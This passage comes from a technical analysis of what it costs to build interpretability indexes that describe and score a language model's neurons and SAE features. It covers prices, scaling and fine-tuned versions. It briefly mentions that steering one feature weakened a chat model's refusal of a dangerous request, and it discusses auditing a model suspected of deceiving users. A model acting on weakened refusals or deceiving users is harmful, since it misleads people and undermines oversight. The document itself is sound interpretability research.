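The cost of an index depends on the size of the subject model in two ways. To collect activations, a pipeline has to run the whole model over the probe dataset, so this step grows with the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the amount of text. The cost of describing and scoring grows with the number of units. Roughly,

$$\text{cost}\approx c_1PT+(c_2+c_3)N$$

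Here $P$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, $T$ is the number of tokens in the probe dataset and $N$ is the number of units. The constant $c_1$ is the price of computation, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the prices of describing and scoring one unit.

### Counting the neurons

In a dense model, where every token passes through all the weights, the number of MLP neurons is the number of layers times the number per layer. The table shows this count for three dense models and also includes DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024.

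| Model | Parameters | Neurons per layer | MLP neurons | Parameters per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 6,400 in 48 layers | 307,200 | 4,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 14,336 in 32 layers | 458,752 | 17,400 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 53,248 in 126 layers | 6,709,248 | 60,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 18,432 in 3 layers, 526,336 in 58 layers | 30,582,784 | 21,900 |

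The larger Llama model has 50 times as many parameters as the smaller one but only 15 times as many neurons. This is because each neuron has weights for every number in the residual stream, so widening a model makes its neurons bigger as well as more numerous. If a developer doubles both the depth and the width, the model has twice as many layers, twice as many neurons in each and twice as many weights per neuron. That is eight times the weights but four times the neurons, which gives

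$$N\propto P^{2/3}$$

For a fiftyfold increase in parameters, the formula predicts about 14 times as many neurons, close to the real figure.

This rule doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 layers each have 257 small MLPs, called experts, with 2,048 neurons per expert. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token. The model has 1.7 times as many parameters as the largest Llama but 4.6 times as many neurons.

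Each token reaches fewer than 4% of those neurons. On average, a routed expert processes one token in 32, so a probe dataset of 10 million tokens gives each of its neurons only about 310,000 chances to activate. A pipeline would need 32 times as much text to observe these neurons as often as those in a dense model. If the router sends certain kinds of text to certain experts, a narrow dataset could leave some experts almost unexamined.

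For SAE features, $N$ is the dictionary size, which researchers choose. It can be large even for a small model. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) used a dictionary of 524,288 features for Llama-3.2-1B, which is more features than the 8-billion-parameter Llama has neurons.

### Collection costs little

Processing 512 million tokens for the Llama-3-8B catalogue described earlier took about 12 hours on one A100. Choi and colleagues paid $5,174 for 2,891 hours on the same kind of GPU, or about $1.79 an hour. At that rate, processing the catalogue's tokens would have cost around $21. Transluce spent $21,125, about a thousand times as much, to describe and score the neurons of a model of the same size.

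The 405-billion-parameter Llama would need about 50 times the computation. If the hardware ran equally efficiently, collecting from 512 million tokens would cost about $1,100, while descriptions at Transluce's price would cost $309,000. Collecting from 10 billion tokens would still cost only about $21,000. But the collection costs depend heavily on the software. GLUScope took ten times as long as the Llama catalogue to process a twenty-fifth as much text.

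Index builders can therefore use a much larger and more varied set of probe texts than most have so far, as long as they keep only a short list of examples for each unit.

### Published prices

The next table shows published cost estimates as a price per million units, along with the resulting cost for 34 million features, the size of Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can't index that model, so the last column only shows the scale of the expense. Token prices have changed since the older estimates.

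| Estimate | Per million units | What the price covers | 34 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, according to EleutherAI (2024) | $133,000 | Not itemised | $4.5 million |
| EleutherAI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | $5,700 | Description and a brief score | $193,000 |
| EleutherAI with Llama 3.1 (2024) | $870 | Apparently the same | $29,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues (2025) | $200 | Description only | $6,800 |
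| Paulo and colleagues, with fuzzing | $6,960 | Description and a score on 100 passages | $237,000 |
| Choi and colleagues (2024) | $23,000 | 25 candidate descriptions, each with a simulation score | $783,000 |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | $23,500 | One description and three scores | $799,000 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando with GPT-4o mini (2026) | $6,100 | An agent's tests and four revisions | $207,000 |
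| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando with GPT-5.4, projected | $124,000 | The same | $4.2 million |

EleutherAI's original figures for describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features were about $200,000 with earlier methods, $8,500 with Claude and $1,300 with Llama. Transluce reported $0.046 per neuron, but each neuron has two descriptions, so the table uses half that amount for an SAE feature. None of the prices includes collecting activations or training an autoencoder.

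The most expensive estimate for the whole dictionary is more than 600 times the cheapest, and much of the difference comes from scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a fuzzing score costs over 30 times as much as the description it tests. Simulation with Llama 3.1 70B costs $36,000 per million features if the scorer predicts all the activations at once. This requires the probabilities the scorer assigns to the tokens of its prompt, which the providers of leading commercial models don't supply. Predicting one token at a time costs $187,000 per million features with Llama and almost $2.2 million with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

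Training a specialised scorer can greatly reduce the cost of testing descriptions. Transluce's fine-tuned simulator tested about 23 million candidate descriptions on 25 excerpts each, at a cost of $226 per million descriptions. At Paulo and colleagues' lowest simulation price, the same test would cost about $9,000 per million. Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator may give higher scores to descriptions that people find harder to interpret.

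### What the low prices leave out

The estimate of $200 per million descriptions looks too low. Each prompt contains 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens before any instructions. Paulo and colleagues' scoring estimates imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, the excerpts alone would cost $435 per million features. Perhaps they assumed a cheaper provider for the descriptions, but the total would be small either way.

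EleutherAI's prices for 2024 include very little scoring. It estimates that Claude would cost $3,400 per million descriptions and $2,540 per million detection or fuzzing scores, which roughly matches its total of $8,500 for 1.5 million features. Those scores use only five examples per feature, compared with 70 in EleutherAI's own experiments. With 70 examples, scoring with Claude would cost about $36,000 per million features, and the supposed saving over earlier methods would shrink from about 24-fold to little more than threefold.

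Reliable scores would cost even more. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment, a detection score for Pythia-160M would have needed 14 draws of 20 passages, or 280 passages per feature, to reach good reliability. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, scoring 34 million features this way would cost about $560,000. Scoring only a random sample of features would cost less and is enough to estimate an index's average quality, but it would leave most entries without scores.

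Some useful checks are cheap. Transluce published the same scores it had used to choose among the 25 candidates, and cited cost as its reason for not retesting every chosen candidate on new excerpts. It estimated that this would have taken 116 GPU hours, or about $208 at the rate it paid, which is 1% of what it had already spent. On a sample of 100 neurons, the scores on new excerpts differed from the published ones by only 0.04 on average, so the published scores are probably not far off.

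Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best candidate description follows a power law in the number generated, with the largest gains from the first few. An explainer fine-tuned on earlier winning descriptions needed 50 candidates per neuron to reach a score that the original explainer reached with about 150.

The agent's cost is less certain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested it on 26 features with GPT-4o mini. It made 13 calls to the language model per feature and cost $0.0061 per feature, which they put at 34 times the cost of a single pass. They project a cost under $0.13 per feature with a frontier model, but the same projection gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured. At GPT-5.4's listed token prices, which are 67 times GPT-4o mini's, the tokens the agent actually used would cost about $0.41 per feature, or $14 million for the whole dictionary.

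The agent also took almost three minutes per feature. At that rate, running it on 34 million features would take 190 years with one agent, or about ten weeks with 1,000 agents in parallel.

A large laboratory could afford a basic index of almost any current model and could probably afford to test a small part of it carefully, but testing every entry that carefully would be expensive.

### Whether larger models are harder to describe

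Spending more on descriptions wouldn't help much if they became worse as models grew. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of OpenAI's scaling experiments, scores fell steeply as the model being explained grew and rose only slowly as the model writing the explanations grew. If both trends continued, better explainers would not make up for the drop in scores on larger models.

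Transluce reported higher scores on a larger model, but much of the increase comes from the scorer. Its descriptions averaged 0.61 on a sample of neurons from a model five times the size of GPT-2 XL, for which OpenAI's index averaged 0.151. When Choi and colleagues rescored Transluce's descriptions with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, using OpenAI's prompting method instead of the fine-tuned simulator, the average fell to 0.38. The average for the human expert's descriptions fell from 0.55 to 0.34.

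The choice of simulator therefore accounts for about half of the difference between 0.151 and 0.61. The rest could come from better descriptions or from other changes. Transluce describes positive and negative activations separately, and its test includes a larger share of top-activating excerpts. The neurons of the two models may also differ for reasons unrelated to size.

Nor do later studies agree that depth is the problem:

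- In OpenAI's index, scores fell towards the later layers.
- In Transluce's index, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.
- Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features in the earliest layers had lower scores, with little change after the first few layers.

If later layers aren't generally harder to describe, OpenAI's suggested explanation can't fully explain the trend. The trend may still hold for other models. Testing it would require describing neurons from small and large models of one family with the same probe texts, explainer and scorer. None of these later studies did that.

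Results for SAE features are mixed. EleutherAI's descriptions scored lower for Llama-3-8B than for GPT-2. EleutherAI suggested that the Llama features might need more complex descriptions, or that the Llama dictionary was too small relative to the layer it came from. Heap and colleagues found that scores rose with the size of the subject model, but scores also rose with size when they replaced the models' weights with random numbers.

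Dictionary size could explain both results. Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries get higher scores, so a comparison between subject models means little unless their dictionaries are similar in size. They also found that SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. A larger dictionary may offset some of the difficulty of a larger model, but it also has more entries to describe.

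An experiment from OpenAI's 2023 paper, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, also suggests that the choice of unit matters more than the explainer. The researchers started with random directions in one layer of activations. They had GPT-4 describe each direction, adjusted it so that its activations better matched the predictions from the description, and repeated both steps. These directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions well, but the procedure favors directions that are easy to describe. The result therefore doesn't show that these directions matter to how the model works, or that a set of them could cover everything the layer does.

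### New versions of a model

Nearly every field of an index entry depends on the model's weights, which training changes. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, the neuron at a given address has no particular connection to the one at the same address in the old model, so the new model needs an entirely new index. At Transluce's price, indexing ten separately trained models the size of the largest Llama would cost about $3.1 million.

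Fine-tuning is a less clear case. Turning a base model into a chat model starts from the existing weights, so many neurons may behave much as before. But the old index doesn't show which neurons have changed, and those are probably the ones that matter to someone examining the new version.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give two examples of SAE features that remained usable after fine-tuning. Amplifying a feature related to Spanish language and culture in the base model Gemma-2-2B changed its continuation of "Hello, my name is" from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at a university in Costa Rica. In the chat version, amplifying the same feature changed a holiday recommendation from Italy to "España". The agent found the other feature while looking for units related to explosives. Applying it in reverse weakened the chat model's refusal of one dangerous request but did not affect an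 unrelated refusal.

Two chosen examples can't show how many entries survive fine-tuning. Both tests used strong interventions, with a factor of 50, and examined only the features' effect on the output. A feature could keep that effect but respond to different inputs after fine-tuning, which would make its description wrong.

Collecting activations costs little, so a pipeline could update an index without rebuilding it. It would run the same probe texts through the old and new versions of the network, compare each neuron's activations, and write new descriptions only for neurons whose activations had changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, processing 512 million tokens with both versions would cost around $42, compared with $21,125 to describe every neuron again. The comparison would miss changes that affect only text absent from the probe dataset, such as a new response to a rare phrase.

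With SAE features, the index's makers also have to choose between keeping the old autoencoder and training a new one. The old autoencoder may have no direction for something the model has just learned, but the existing entries won't apply to a new one.

### Describing only the units a prompt needs

A user with a question about one answer from the model doesn't need most of an index. Chen and colleagues therefore select units first and describe them afterwards. Their units are the features of cross-layer transcoders, the relatives of the autoencoder mentioned earlier, and each can add to the residual stream at several later layers. One of their tasks uses prompts like "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", where the next word should be "Arthur". The procedure is as follows:

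1. Run the prompt and an altered version of it, and record every feature's activation at every token.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributed to the difference between the model's two outputs.
3. Keep the $K$ largest contributions.
4. Describe those features from their top activating examples and score the descriptions.

Step 2 uses the formula

$$S=\sum_s(\Delta a\,W_s)\cdot g_s$$

where $\Delta a$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts and $W_s$ is what one unit of activation adds to the residual stream at a later place $s$. The gradient $g_s$ measures how much a small change at that place would affect the output. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and each unit of activation raises the model's preference for "Arthur" by 0.2. Its score is then 2 × 0.2, or 0.4.

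Gradients are fast because one forward and one backward pass through the model give estimates for all features. Testing each feature separately takes more than 4,000 passes per prompt. For 2,000 prompts, Chen and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU with gradients and about 200 hours with separate tests.

At $0.0235 per feature, describing and scoring 100 features costs $2.35. A prompt produced an average of 4,188 non-zero activations in Llama-3.2-1B, and describing and scoring a feature for each would cost $98.42, or 42 times as much. This somewhat overstates the difference, since a feature that is active on several tokens is counted several times but needs only one description.

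More importantly, 100 features only partly explain the model's answer. Chen and colleagues measured what share of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains when only the selected features are active. The table shows the averages for the better of their two selection methods.

| Features kept | Cost per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.18 | 30% | 34% |
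| 100 | $2.35 | 35% | 40% |
| 200 | $4.70 | 43% | 55% |
| 400 | $9.40 | 58% | 74% |
| 800 | $18.80 | 76% | 90% |

The results for Gemma vary a lot between prompts. In Llama, recovering around three quarters of the preference takes 800 features, which reduces the saving from 42-fold to about fivefold. Chen and colleagues concentrate on 200 features or fewer because people can't easily follow a larger explanation.

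They also report that it takes about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match their best 100, but that is nearly all the active features in the Llama model. A more realistic alternative is to choose the features with the highest activations, which is roughly what a passage search on Neuronpedia does. This takes about 400 features in Llama and 800 in Gemma to match the output that Chen and colleagues got with 100. Their method still greatly reduces the number of features needed, but by a factor of four to eight rather than forty.

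Savings grow when users can reuse descriptions. Across 2,000 prompts, only about 4,400 different features were selected for Llama. Describing and scoring them would cost $103, compared with $12,321 for the full dictionary. But the prompts were all variations on the same few sentence patterns, so they involved many of the same features. If every prompt needed 100 new features, the full index would be cheaper after about 5,200 prompts.

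### What selective description misses

The selection formula leaves out anything that is the same in both prompts. If a feature makes the model continue with a person's name, and both prompts call for a name, then $\Delta a$ may be zero, in which case the feature won't be selected. The explanation will then cover the choice between names but not why the model produces a name at all. A user who wants to know that has to think of a different comparison.

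Small budgets also drop features that contribute to the structure of an answer. One Llama feature is active on the "and" that joins two names, as in "Arthur and Ruby". Chen and colleagues' method kept it at a budget of 100 but dropped it at 50.

Testing features one at a time can also miss those that work together. When Chen and colleagues swapped the activations of single features, only about 255 per prompt had any effect in Llama and 185 in Gemma, partly because other features compensated. A second version of their method gives extra weight to features with a larger effect in combination. It recovered a feature that responds to words starting with "J", which seems to help another feature recognise names such as "Jacob". With 50 features, this version matched the original method's results with 75. With 200 or more, the two gave almost the same results.

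The greatest limitation of selection is that it needs a prompt on which the model already shows the behaviour. Someone who suspects that a model has learned to deceive users, but has never seen it do so, has no such prompt. With a full index, they could search the descriptions for deception, although many of the matches may be false. They could also browse the index and find units they had no reason to look for. Chen and colleagues recommend treating their selected descriptions as approximations and warn that heavy pruning can hide subtle computations spread over many features.

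The two approaches can be combined. EleutherAI proposed using cheap methods to map the relevant features and more expensive ones to study them in detail. For 34 million features, single-pass descriptions and embedding scores would cost between $24,000 and $32,000, depending on which estimate of the description cost is right. Running an agent on the 10,000 features most relevant to a question would add about $61 with GPT-4o mini, or $4,100 with GPT-5.4 at the measured token use.

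This plan's weak point is choosing which features deserve the extra work. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to separate good descriptions from bad, but these scores agree only weakly with simulation scores. A user with a particular prompt can instead choose features by their estimated contribution to the output, which doesn't depend on the cheap descriptions being right.
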